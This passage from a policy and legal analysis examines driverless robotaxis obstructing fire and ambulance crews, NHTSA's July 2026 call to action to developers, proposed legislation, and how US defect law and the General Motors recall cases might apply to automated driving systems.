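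| April 16, 2023, near Geary Boulevard, San Francisco | A Cruise car blocked an engine that was to supply water | Not recorded | False alarm |
| April 25, 2023, Roanoke Street, San Francisco | A Waymo stopped facing a fire truck in a single lane | Not recorded | The truck had to back up |
| December 20, 2025, San Francisco | A Waymo held up an ambulance during a power outage | 40 minutes | Not stated |
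| March 1, 2026, Nueces Street, Austin | A Waymo stopped in the middle of the street in front of an ambulance | The ambulance took another route | No significant effect on patient care, according to the city's ambulance service |

Two of these delays did not matter because, by luck, one alarm was false and the other call was canceled. The cars would have behaved the same way had the emergencies been real.

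The 2025 case was part of a much larger failure, which began when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can cross a dark intersection, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) emphasized the number of disabled lights and the resulting gridlock. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but requests for confirmation piled up, and cars stood in the road while they waited for a response.

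SFCTA counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead described the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars may have stopped more than once, so fewer separate cars may have been involved. There was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings, though some stops may have happened away from traffic lights.

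SFCTA reports that Waymo cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires in San Francisco, one of them the substation fire that caused a power outage. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire on Grant Avenue. Waymo suspended service at about 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

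Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but they do not all make the same one at once. Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so if one car mishandles an event, hundreds can do the same. An average rate of interference is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a disaster.

Koopman blamed Waymo's management of its operations rather than the cars' software, but William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams would have cleared if the cars could proceed without asking a human. The 7,000 successful crossings support his argument for dark traffic lights. It is much weaker for fire scenes, where cars have driven over hoses without asking a human. Making cars stop less readily could mean that they block fewer ambulances but drive into firefighters' work areas more often.

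### Remote assistance and its limits

Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote assistance in February 2026 and wrote to NHTSA about the results on March 31. He found that remote employees generally guide the cars rather than drive them, and accepted that remote assistance can be a valuable backup. He objected that the companies differed widely in where they based these employees, what qualifications they required and how much connection delay they allowed. The companies also refused to disclose how often employees step in. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate.

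Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Half of the agents work in the Philippines. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But if 1,000 cars ask for help at once and each request takes a minute, the last car waits about 14 minutes. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published how long requests took during the outage, but they show why the peak number of requests matters more than the average.

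Waymo's separate hotline for responders failed on the same night. San Francisco's emergency department called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covered a hearing the following March, reported that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps. Waymo has since updated its software for dark intersections, revised its power outage procedures and improved staffing for major incidents, all without a recall. It declined to tell the city how many people it had added.

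Some city supervisors were alarmed that agents in the Philippines were guiding cars through an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference. That is plausible for the outage, where the main problem was the number of requests. But Markey's finding about connection delays suggests that distance could matter in other cases.

Reaching an employee does not always solve the problem either. In the Roanoke Street case, a fire officer spoke to a Waymo employee through the car and asked for the car to pull into the driveway beside it. The employee replied, "yes, I understand", but the car did not move. After reviewing sample incidents in 2023, both Cruise and Waymo acknowledged errors by their remote staff. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the 2026 hearing that remote operators still cannot move the car in some cases.

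### What the plans tell crews to do

Companies publish plans that explain to police and firefighters how to deal with their driverless cars. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), for example, describes a Model Y designed to detect flashing lights and sirens with cameras and sound sensors, then slow down and yield or pull over. To stop the car, an officer follows it with lights and siren on, waits for its hazard lights to flash at about twice the normal speed, and talks to a Tesla employee by phone or through the car's speakers.

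The officer should then check that a blue steering wheel icon has disappeared from the touchscreen. The officer should also box the car in on all sides with objects its cameras can see and put blocks against its wheels. Opening a door should also keep it from driving off. These precautions make sense because the car might otherwise move without warning while firefighters are working around it.

They are less useful to an ambulance crew that needs the car moved. The crew must ask the Tesla employee to move it. If that does not work, a uniformed responder can show a badge to a camera on the side of the car, wait for Tesla to verify it, and then drive the car away. The last resort is towing. A Cybercab has no pedals, so it would need a different procedure. Most officers would try hand signals first, but the plan's instructions for dealing with the car on the road do not mention them.

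The procedure for traffic stops has another weakness. When a vehicle with a siren comes up behind a driverless car, the car has to determine whether the vehicle is trying to pass or pulling it over. If a Tesla identifies a traffic stop, it parks, switches off its automated driving and stays put until an employee intervenes. An error on a narrow street could therefore leave an ambulance stuck behind it.

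Crews can also ask a company to keep its cars away. Tesla will set up a geofence, a virtual boundary that its robotaxis should not cross, within 1,000 feet of an emergency for about an hour. The caller has to supply a badge number and the latitude and longitude of the closure. That is a lot to ask of a fire commander in the first minutes of a fire, when stray cars are likely to do the most harm. Austin officials expected a 1,000-foot geofence from Waymo on the night of the shooting, but it went up slowly and was significantly smaller.

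San Francisco wants its "avoid the area" alerts to go into Waymo's software automatically. Waymo's representative could not commit to that at the March hearing.

When remote help fails, responders end up moving the cars themselves. They did this twice during San Francisco's outage, while Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved about 60 other cars. In Austin, a police officer moved the Waymo that had blocked the ambulance. Waymo has given in-person training to more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies, and Austin's ambulance service credited training with resolving that incident quickly. But Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, by a writer with first-responder training, found that Waymo's slides offered little beyond a phone number for dealing with a car that does not respond.

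### What Texas responders asked for

The Texas A&M Transportation Institute spent 20 months studying these encounters for the state's transportation department. In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, crash data and state laws, and interviewed responders and highway assistance crews. They also held a summit with responders, regulators and developers in April 2024. From this work they compiled 19 scenarios, such as stopping a car with no driver or directing one around a closed road, and wrote a guide for each.

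Responders wanted to be able to tell at a glance that a car was driverless, whether its system was engaged and whom to call, but developers worried that conspicuous markings would make other motorists drive strangely around the cars. Responders also wanted a way to switch off the automated driving themselves, a shared system for exchanging information about road closures, and one standard training course instead of a different one from each company. Participants at the summit doubted that the standard hand signals in Texas's rules were adequate for driverless cars. This suggests that part of the solution may be for police to change their gestures, although an officer responding to a shooting may not remember a special signal for robotaxis.

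Trefz and colleagues recommended a federal minimum standard for interaction plans and a change in Texas law to require such plans for deployment. They also called for mandatory training and public reporting of incidents throughout the state. The study is better evidence of what responders need than of how often things go wrong, because it relied heavily on interviews and discussion. The researchers acknowledged that its procedures still needed testing with working driverless cars. At the time, companies could test in Texas without permission, so the researchers could not compile a complete list of operators. Texas has since moved to require licenses and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

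### The missing rate

No complete count of these incidents exists. Austin's public dashboard listed 248 reports about driverless cars between 2023 and April 2026, but it mixes interference with collisions and stalled cars, and the city does not verify the reports. Many incidents probably go unrecorded because fire crews are busy at the scene, though a burst of press coverage could prompt crews to report more of them.

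There is also no agreement on what to divide a count of failures by. Encounters with emergency vehicles would be a better choice than miles driven, because a car can go a long way without meeting an ambulance. A Waymo spokesperson put these encounters at 50,000 a week in California alone, according to *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* on Live in the Future, a small website. If the figure is right, a failure in one encounter out of 10,000 would still mean five failures a week. But an ambulance passing in the opposite direction is much easier to handle than a fire in a narrow street, and a single rate would hide that difference.

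A fair comparison would also need a matching rate for human drivers, and there isn't one. People block emergency vehicles too, and in California a driver who fails to yield faces a $490 fine. In San Francisco's reports, a garbage truck was part of the obstruction on 17th Street, and a crew held up by two Cruise cars on Geary Street in March 2023 said double-parked cars were a growing problem there. Firefighters filed a report because a driverless car was involved and might not have filed one for the double-parked cars alone, so the record cannot show that robotaxis are worse than human drivers. It does show that a robotaxi is harder to move than a car whose driver can hear a firefighter shout.

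It is also unclear whether the cars are improving. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told NHTSA in a private meeting that her city was seeing "backsliding" on problems that had improved. Her remark is weak evidence of a trend because it reached the public through WIRED and then Jalopnik, whose article also misplaces the Austin shooting in San Francisco. The companies' driving logs would be much stronger evidence, and NHTSA can demand them in a defect investigation. But it had not opened one into interference with responders by mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). By then, NHTSA had already told developers that it saw "a clear pattern".

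## The July 2026 letter to developers and the meetings after it

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, addressed his letter of July 8, 2026 to "Driverless Automated Driving System Developers" and named no company. He begins and ends the two-page letter (NHTSA, 2026) by praising the technology, and describes federal policy as a "Goldilocks approach" that removes obstacles to innovation without neglecting safety. In the middle he is much blunter, calling interference with police and other first responders unacceptable and telling companies to start fixing it immediately.

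### The letter, claim by claim

The letter's main factual claim is that over several months NHTSA had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Morrison says the agency documented multiple instances but gives no number, dates or places, so outsiders cannot check how large the pattern is. Some of the likely evidence is public. According to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026), leaders of emergency services complained to federal regulators in a private meeting in March that their crews were losing time to frozen and stuck cars. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May. Together with the ambulance blocked in Austin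 that March, these reports make a pattern easy to believe.

Morrison also calls the interference a "recent, disturbing trend", which is harder to establish. Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, so incidents could have become more common even if each car handled emergencies as well as before. San Francisco firefighters had reported the same kinds of failure by 2023, so the problem is not recent.

The letter lists three kinds of failure: some cars drove into the middle of emergency scenes, some got in the way of ambulances or fire crews, and some missed or responded improperly to cues such as flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Police hand signals are not on the list, although police officials in four cities had complained about how cars handle them. Morrison offers the cues only as examples, so he presumably expects developers to handle hand signals too. The letter also doesn't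 discuss how to move a car once it is stuck. Morrison raised that problem a week later in Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), noting that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis away.

The letter cites no crashes or crash rates, and it mentions road deaths only at the end, as something the technology could reduce. Morrison claims that a car that cannot safely interact with first responders endangers the public. This claim depends on the car delaying crews when lives may be at stake, so a company cannot answer the letter with a low crash rate. But Morrison does not identify anyone whom a delay harmed. In the best-documented cases, the alarm was false, the call was canceled, or the ambulance found another route. Safety regulators normally act on risk, but the letter does not indicate how large this risk is.

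Morrison adds that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. This is a good reason to take the conduct seriously, but it does not give NHTSA a penalty to impose. Axios noted that it is unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same conduct. States handle traffic fines, and a driverless car has no driver to jail. Fines that deter individuals may also have little effect on a large company. A company that blocked one ambulance every day for a year would owe about $179,000 at California's $490 fine for failing to yield.

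Finally, Morrison denies that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for situations so rare or extreme that a system may not be ready for them. Waymo's estimate of its weekly encounters with emergency vehicles suggests that such encounters are routine, and even difficult scenes are predictable in a large city. A developer might reasonably leave a freak event to remote staff, but that is much harder to defend for events that happen somewhere in the service area every week.

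### What "functional insufficiency" means

Morrison describes the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately as a "functional insufficiency". He does not define the term or say where it comes from, but engineers know it from ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part is working as designed, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a dead sensor or a failed processor.

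The standard divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means the designers' description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong for some situation. A performance insufficiency means the technology cannot do what the description requires, even if the description is sound. Either can remain harmless for years until the car meets a "triggering condition", a feature of the situation that leads the system to behave hazardously.

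If a car drives toward a fire because its software cannot detect heavy smoke, the smoke is the triggering condition and the weak detection is a performance insufficiency. If a car correctly detects an ambulance but cannot determine how to respond, and stops in the only lane because its designers programmed it to stop when uncertain, the problem is better described as an insufficiency of specification, since a different rule for narrow streets might help and better cameras would not.

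ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazards and to search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. After Morrison's letter, no developer can plausibly call emergency scenes an unknown hazard.

The term matters because a company might otherwise defend itself by saying that nothing was broken. Under ISO 21448, a car can be unsafe even when its brakes and sensors work and its software follows its instructions, because the instructions may be the problem.

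The standard is not binding in the United States, however, and a functional insufficiency is not automatically a safety defect. Morrison never uses the word "defect" in the letter. To force a recall, NHTSA would have to show that the insufficiency posed an unreasonable risk to safety.

### What the letter asks for and what it can compel

The letter asks developers and operators to prioritize the problem and to present their solutions to NHTSA in meetings. It contains no order, penalty, reporting duty or deadline for a working fix, so ignoring it would not by itself break any law. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, calls it a "public call to action". In *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fischer (2026) also distinguishes the letter from a binding rule and notes that it sets no performance standard.

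The letter's only threat is that NHTSA will "continue to exercise our enforcement authority" against developers that do not address significant safety concerns. NHTSA already had that authority under existing law. By contrast, a company that fails to report a crash under the Standing General Order faces daily fines.

A call to action can still put pressure on companies. It is public, so customers, city officials and investors can ask what a company has done about it, and the company can't easily say later that it didn't know about the problem. Some companies also need the agency's goodwill. On July 29, NHTSA exempted Zoox from rules requiring human controls, on the condition that it report events such as crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026). Zoox now has a binding duty to report some events that don't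 involve a crash. NHTSA can't impose the same duty in this way on a company whose cars already comply with the federal standards, because that company doesn't need an exemption.

At about the time of the letter, NHTSA also gave first responders a way to report problems with driverless cars. Gomez (2026), in *The Washington Update*, a newsletter of the International Association of Fire Chiefs, told members that the agency's First Responder Incident Advanced Reporting form now covered safety concerns about automated vehicles that they see on duty. Responders can fill out the confidential form on a phone and remain anonymous, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's *Help Improve Vehicle Safety with New NHTSA Reporting Form*. The form could capture incidents that the Standing General Order leaves out because there was no collision. But reporting is voluntary, so the form is better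 suited to finding problems than to measuring how often they happen.

Later in July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which builds on Morrison's letter and would add binding duties. SFCTA described the issue as having bipartisan interest, citing the letter from the Trump administration's regulator. The table compares the letter with Fischer's description of the bill.

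| Issue | Morrison's letter | Mullin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the company | Not mentioned | A 24-hour hotline with a 30-second response standard, within 90 days of enactment |
| Keeping cars away from a scene | Cars must "get out of the way" | Cars must comply within two minutes with official notices to avoid an area, which can last up to 72 hours |
| Instructions for crews | Not mentioned | Guides for every emergency agency in the operating area, with updates within five days of a material change |
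| How well cars must perform | Detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately | An NHTSA rule with minimum standards within two years |
| If a company does nothing | Possible use of existing enforcement powers | Civil penalties |

The hotline requirement addresses failures that better driving software would not fix, such as the long waits on Waymo's line during San Francisco's power outage. The two-minute rule would probably be harder to meet. A car still a few streets away can go around a closed area, but one already inside may be stuck behind the fire engines it is supposed to avoid.

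### Morrison's speech in San Diego

Morrison explained his approach at an SAE International symposium in San Diego. NHTSA's transcript is undated, but Reuters reported in advance that he would speak on Thursday, which was July 30, 2026. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, Morrison said that NHTSA was meeting several companies about their plans "starting this morning", so the meetings began a day before the end of the month. The letter's promise to "schedule meetings" by the end of the month could mean either arranging or holding them.

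Morrison said a number of developers had already brought the agency plans, and many had responded very positively, "including issuing a recall". He presumably meant Zoox's recall over heavy smoke, which followed the letter. He called the conversations so far fruitful and promised to watch for "meaningful changes and solutions". This is encouraging, but it is the regulator's own assessment after three weeks, and he did not describe any of the plans in the speech.

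Morrison also explained that NHTSA can open a defect investigation if a safety problem is unique to one manufacturer, and can issue a call to action if the problem affects the industry generally. A call to action may come before investigations of individual developers, so the letter was a first step toward possible enforcement. Morrison made the same threat more directly to Reuters, saying that NHTSA would use its full enforcement authority if it kept seeing issues.

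He argued for starting with a letter on the grounds that it is neither fair nor good policy to play "whack-a-mole" by punishing companies one at a time without saying what the agency expects. A letter is also practical because it can reach every developer on the same day, while an investigation can take more than a year and examines one manufacturer's vehicles. If several companies' cars have trouble with flares and cones, it makes little sense to wait for each company's cars to block an ambulance before acting.

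The weakness of this argument is that the letter's expectations are vague. Cars must recognize an emergency and get out of the way, but the letter doesn't specify how quickly, or what a car should do if moving would bring it close to a firefighter. NHTSA has started work on voluntary guidance and driving tests that may eventually answer these questions. So far, though, Morrison has not given companies a way to know when they have fixed the problems he raised.

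Relying on voluntary cooperation also limits the evidence NHTSA gets, because a company can choose what to present in a meeting about solutions. In a defect investigation, NHTSA can demand the company's driving logs.

### What is known about the meetings

Little about these meetings is public. Morrison did not say in the speech which companies took part, what they promised or when they would have to deliver it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a press release from the same time, lists emergency responder interactions among the topics for new guidance but does not mention the meetings.

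NHTSA also arranged discussions separate from the company meetings. At the San Diego symposium, it held a working session on first responders and driving performance on the afternoon of the speech. Morrison announced that the agency would hold its annual research meeting in Washington on December 1 and 2, 2026. The first day would focus on automated vehicles, with research presentations in the morning and a workshop on the guidance in the afternoon. The agenda was about developing guidance, and Morrison did not present the meeting as a report on companies' progress on their July promises.

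Later events are better evidence of whether anything changed, but they are mixed. In November, Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The recall shows that Waymo was addressing one of the problems at emergency scenes, but its cars still had that problem four months after the letter. Outsiders cannot tell whether the July meetings contributed to the recall.

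City officials were also still asking NHTSA for more in September. The National Association of City Transportation Officials summarized its comments on the agency's planned guidance in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which reports that first responders cannot move the cars quickly from emergency scenes. The association asked NHTSA to address this in the guidance and to state what it expects of remote assistance.

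### Reactions and the complaint about looser rules

Axios wrote that there was "no mistaking" that Waymo was Morrison's target, and Waymo declined to comment to Axios on the letter. Axios is probably right, since Waymo ran driverless cars in 11 American cities at the time and the best-known recent incidents involved its cars. But the recall that Morrison welcomed as a response apparently came from Zoox, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Waymo.

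Fire chiefs reacted cautiously. Their association reported the letter to members without criticizing it. IAFC's *The Washington Update* (2026), another issue of its newsletter, promised that the association would stay involved in federal work on how the cars operate around fire and ambulance crews. San Francisco's fire and police chiefs and Mayor Daniel Lurie went further and backed Mullin's bill.

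Critics of the industry saw the letter as confirming their arguments. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, said in a TWU newsletter that public roads "are not laboratories" and that cars that cannot get out of responders' way do not belong on them. The union has its own interest in the issue because its members include bus drivers. The newsletter also describes gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, when Waymos ran out of power, blocked streets and trapped transit vehicles. Lurie, a notable supporter of driverless cars, asked California to make companies immediately remove or relocate robotaxis in active travel lanes. Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer, complained to Axios that Waymo treats each failure as an isolated incident. This is similar to Morrison's point about edge cases, but she goes further and questions whether the cars have earned the right to keep using city streets.

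Axios also pointed out that the administration was criticizing robotaxis while loosening federal rules to put more of them on the road. NHTSA's press release on the letter lists changes to federal equipment standards and easier exemptions as progress. On July 22, between the letter and the speech, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to lift limits on deployment and to create a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws. According to Fischer, Duffy also asked for national data sharing and for mandatory safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards.

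Morrison answers that the agency is keeping the safety performance each rule requires and removing only the equipment requirements. Under NHTSA's June proposal, for example, a driverless car without a brake pedal would still have to meet the braking requirements. In San Diego, he described this as using a scalpel instead of a hatchet. He also argued that a passenger could misuse a brake pedal in a driverless car. In NHTSA's press release on the July package, he called the combination of fewer barriers, new guidance and strong enforcement "a balanced approach".

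This is a good answer for most of the rules in question. Requirements for windshield wipers or a gear display don't affect whether a car recognizes a fire scene, and keeping them would not have cleared the ambulance's path in Austin. The complaint is stronger when it is about timing. Zoox's recalled fleet had only 105 vehicles, and NHTSA's exemption lets the company deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years while there is still no federal standard for how they should behave around an ambulance.

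Removing manual controls could also worsen one of the problems the letter describes. A police officer could move the Waymo that blocked the ambulance in Austin, but nobody at the scene can drive a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Emergency crews would depend on the company's remote staff or a tow truck to clear the road.

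## What counts as a safety defect, and how NHTSA can force a recall

Morrison did not call interference with emergency crews a defect in the July letter, but NHTSA would have to prove that it is one to force a recall. If a company refused to cooperate, the agency would have to convince a federal judge. The legal test comes from a few lines of the Vehicle Safety Act and several old lawsuits over General Motors wheels, carburetors, steering parts and brakes.

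### Defects in performance

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The definition is circular, but the word "performance" means that a vehicle can be defective because of how it behaves on the road, even if nobody has found a bad part. The Senate's version of the 1966 bill left the word out and treated a defect as a mistake in designing or building the car. Judge Harold Leventhal (1975), reviewing the Act's history in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, found that the House added the word and Congress kept it without explanation.

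Driving is part of a driverless car's performance, whereas if a human driver blocks an ambulance, the driver is at fault and the car has performed normally. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a 2024 settlement, describes the automated driving system (ADS) itself as motor vehicle equipment and Cruise as its manufacturer. So a company that buys ordinary cars and installs its own ADS is responsible for recalling that system if it has a safety defect.

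For a recall, the defect must also relate to "motor vehicle safety". The Code defines this as performance that protects people from an "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and from an "unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident". It also includes "nonoperational safety", which covers hazards such as a parked car catching fire. The Code's list of definitions does not include "accident", which leaves room for argument about whether blocking an ambulance counts.

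### The General Motors cases

Leventhal's opinion, known to lawyers as *Wheels*, was the first by an appeals court on the Act's defect rules. General Motors had fitted 810,000 three-piece wheels to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels failed suddenly. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy campers. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that had stayed within its weight limits.

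Leventhal rejected both definitions. He held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse that a manufacturer can foresee, but ordinary wear doesn't count as a failure. If a part was designed to last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why the part failed. A "significant" number only has to be more than trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much the part matters to safe driving. It will not normally be a large share of the parts made.

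In the case, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 wheel failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one. Even the higher figure is under 0.2% of the wheels, and Leventhal considered the evidence clearly sufficient to show a significant number of failures. By that standard, a fleet that handled 99.8% of emergency scenes properly could still have a defect. The comparison is rough because a wheel usually fails once, while a robotaxi meets emergency vehicles repeatedly.

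Leventhal also noted that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people use the cars differently. Similarly, a rule that makes a robotaxi stop when it is uncertain could be harmless on wide suburban roads but a defect on San Francisco's narrow streets.

He took "unreasonable" to mean a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost, under which manufacturers do not have to build vehicles that never fail. A robotaxi company could use this in its defense by arguing that its cars sometimes block ambulances because they stop readily, and that making them stop less readily would cause collisions.

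Two years later, the same court considered how much risk is unreasonable in a case about engine fires. GM conceded that its carburetors were defective. Workers had inserted some fuel plugs badly, and GM knew of at least 665 fires. But the company predicted no more than three future injuries, partly because many of the cars were no longer on the road. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge J. Skelly Wright (1977) held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many when the hazard was so dangerous and some fires were certain.

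Wright also gave little weight to the fact that few people had been hurt so far. He reasoned that good luck and quick reactions had protected them, and that the luck might not last. His reasoning also fits the San Francisco cases in which the delayed fire crews turned out not to be needed.

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of steering parts that broke and left drivers without control. The majority concluded that the government should have won without a trial, even though an expert had predicted only two future injuries.

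The government sometimes loses in court. *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) concerned GM's X-cars, whose brakes could lock. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that a significant number of failures creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer must then rebut, but it still ruled for GM. GM won again on appeal in 1988.

### NHTSA's 2016 bulletin on automated technology

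In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply these cases to automated driving. The agency considers fully self-driving vehicles subject to its defect power whether or not a federal standard exists. It also considers software, including updates a company installs later, to be motor vehicle equipment.

Under the bulletin, if the cause of a software hazard is known, NHTSA considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road. When the cause of a failure is unknown, NHTSA relies on the record of failures. The rule for known causes could greatly strengthen a case against an ADS, because its developer has detailed logs and can often trace a bad decision to its source. NHTSA would still have to show that the risk was unreasonable.

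To judge whether a problem is a safety defect, NHTSA considers which system is involved, how likely, frequent and severe the hazard is, and whether its cause is known. A low frequency may matter less if the hazard is substantial, and the bulletin gives fire and stalling as examples. Stalling is a useful comparison for robotaxis because the main danger of a stalled car is that other vehicles will hit it.

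The bulletin also cites the X-car appeal for the point that whether a vehicle has a defect can depend, where appropriate, on how often similar vehicles fail. A robotaxi company might therefore argue that human drivers block ambulances as often as its cars do. Nobody has the figures to show this, and a court would first have to decide whether a car with a human driver is the right comparison.

The bulletin has no legal force, and NHTSA can revise it without notice. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. NHTSA could make these arguments in court, but a judge would be free to reject them.

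### When a car delays an ambulance and hits nobody

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a narrow street, an ambulance waits behind it for five minutes, and a patient around the corner dies of a heart attack. Whether the robotaxi has a safety defect depends largely on what "accident" means.

The Code arguably does not cover a robotaxi that delays care for someone having a heart attack. It covers the risk of accidents and the risk of death or injury in an accident, and a heart attack is not an accident. Wright described the Act's basic purpose as reducing motor vehicle accidents, injuries and property damage. In the General Motors cases, the vehicle itself could crash or burn. Even NHTSA's bulletin refers to the severity of the hazard to "the vehicle and occupant", and the patient is not in the robotaxi. A practical objection is that any car with a dead battery can block a street. If delay alone were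 enough, NHTSA could end up regulating traffic jams, which are normally a matter for states and cities.

NHTSA's best reply is to rely on the risk of a collision instead of the delay. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may force the engine to swerve, or another driver may hit the stopped car. A robotaxi that drives into a fire scene may hit a firefighter. The definition doesn't require the defective vehicle to be the one that crashes, and it protects the public, not only the vehicle's occupants. On this view, the defect is the car's inability to recognize and respond to an emergency, which can delay an ambulance or cause a crash like the one between a Cruise car and a fire engine in August 2023. If a court followed Wright's reasoning, NHTSA might need to predict only a few serious collisions.

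A more ambitious argument uses the second half of the definition. The original 1966 wording, which Wright quoted, protected people against unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur", without requiring that the defective vehicle caused the accident. If an ambulance is on its way to a car crash, a robotaxi that delays it makes death from that accident more likely. But this part of the definition most naturally refers to features like seat belts, which protect people during a crash. The argument would also, oddly, cover delays in reaching a crash victim but not a heart patient.

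The collision argument seems strong enough for many of the failures in Morrison's letter, such as driving into an emergency scene or ignoring flares. It is weaker for a car that detects an ambulance, stops gently and then cannot move. The ambulance's driver can see the car and brake in time, so a collision may be very unlikely even if the delay is deadly. NHTSA would then have to rely on the comparison with stalling or persuade a judge to interpret "accident" broadly.

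The General Motors cases do not settle whether a vehicle's tendency to delay emergency crews, without crashing, can be a safety defect. NHTSA's bulletin summarizes the main rulings on defects, and none of them involves that situation.

NHTSA has already investigated dangerous driving that did not cause a collision. It opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo after a media report of one incident, in which a car passed close to children getting off a bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter demanding evidence from Waymo, the agency explained that such behavior could increase the risk of crashes, injuries and property damage. NHTSA has not had to defend this reasoning, based on crash risk, in a case where a car only delayed an ambulance.

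### From the first complaint to a court order

Defect cases start with NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, whose staff look through complaints, company reports and news coverage for signs of a hazard. The table shows the full sequence of steps if a company keeps resisting a recall. Most cases end much earlier, because the company recalls its vehicles or NHTSA closes the investigation.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed | Time |
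|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff look for possible defects | A credible sign of a hazard, which can be a single incident | No fixed time |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA questions the company and looks for similar incidents | Incident records, video and the company's own analysis | Usually months |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA tests vehicles, studies causes and compares similar vehicles | Technical evidence of a defect and an unreasonable risk | Usually longer than the preliminary evaluation |
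| Recall request | NHTSA writes to the company, explains its findings and asks for a recall | Findings that support a recall | Usually weeks for a reply |
| Initial decision | NHTSA formally announces that it has found a safety defect | A documented case that the company can answer | No fixed time |
| Public meeting | The company and others present evidence and arguments | Any evidence that supports or rebuts the initial decision | Three weeks after the initial finding in *Wheels* |
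| Final order | NHTSA orders the company to notify owners and provide a remedy | The whole record, including the company's reply | Nearly 14 months after the meeting in *Wheels* |
| Court enforcement | The government sues if the company refuses | Proof that a safety defect is more likely than not | Often years |

The Congressional Research Service estimates that an investigation takes 4 to 18 months, but this covers only the earlier stages. A company that refuses a final order can make the process much longer, because the government then has to prove its case from the beginning before a judge.

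*Wheels* is a discouraging example because the government still had no final judgment almost seven years after the investigation began. A letter from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader prompted the investigation in September 1968. GM then agreed to replace wheels on trucks with campers and other special bodies, and the agency kept investigating the rest. It ordered GM to notify the remaining owners in November 1970, and the government sued two days later. A trial judge ruled for the government in June 1974, but Leventhal sent the case back in 1975 because GM had a genuine argument that owners had grossly overloaded their trucks.

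The carburetor case was delayed for a different reason. In about 1970, NHTSA decided not to require a notice to owners, relying largely on information from GM that failures would fall sharply. That prediction was badly wrong, and the agency issued an order in December 1974.

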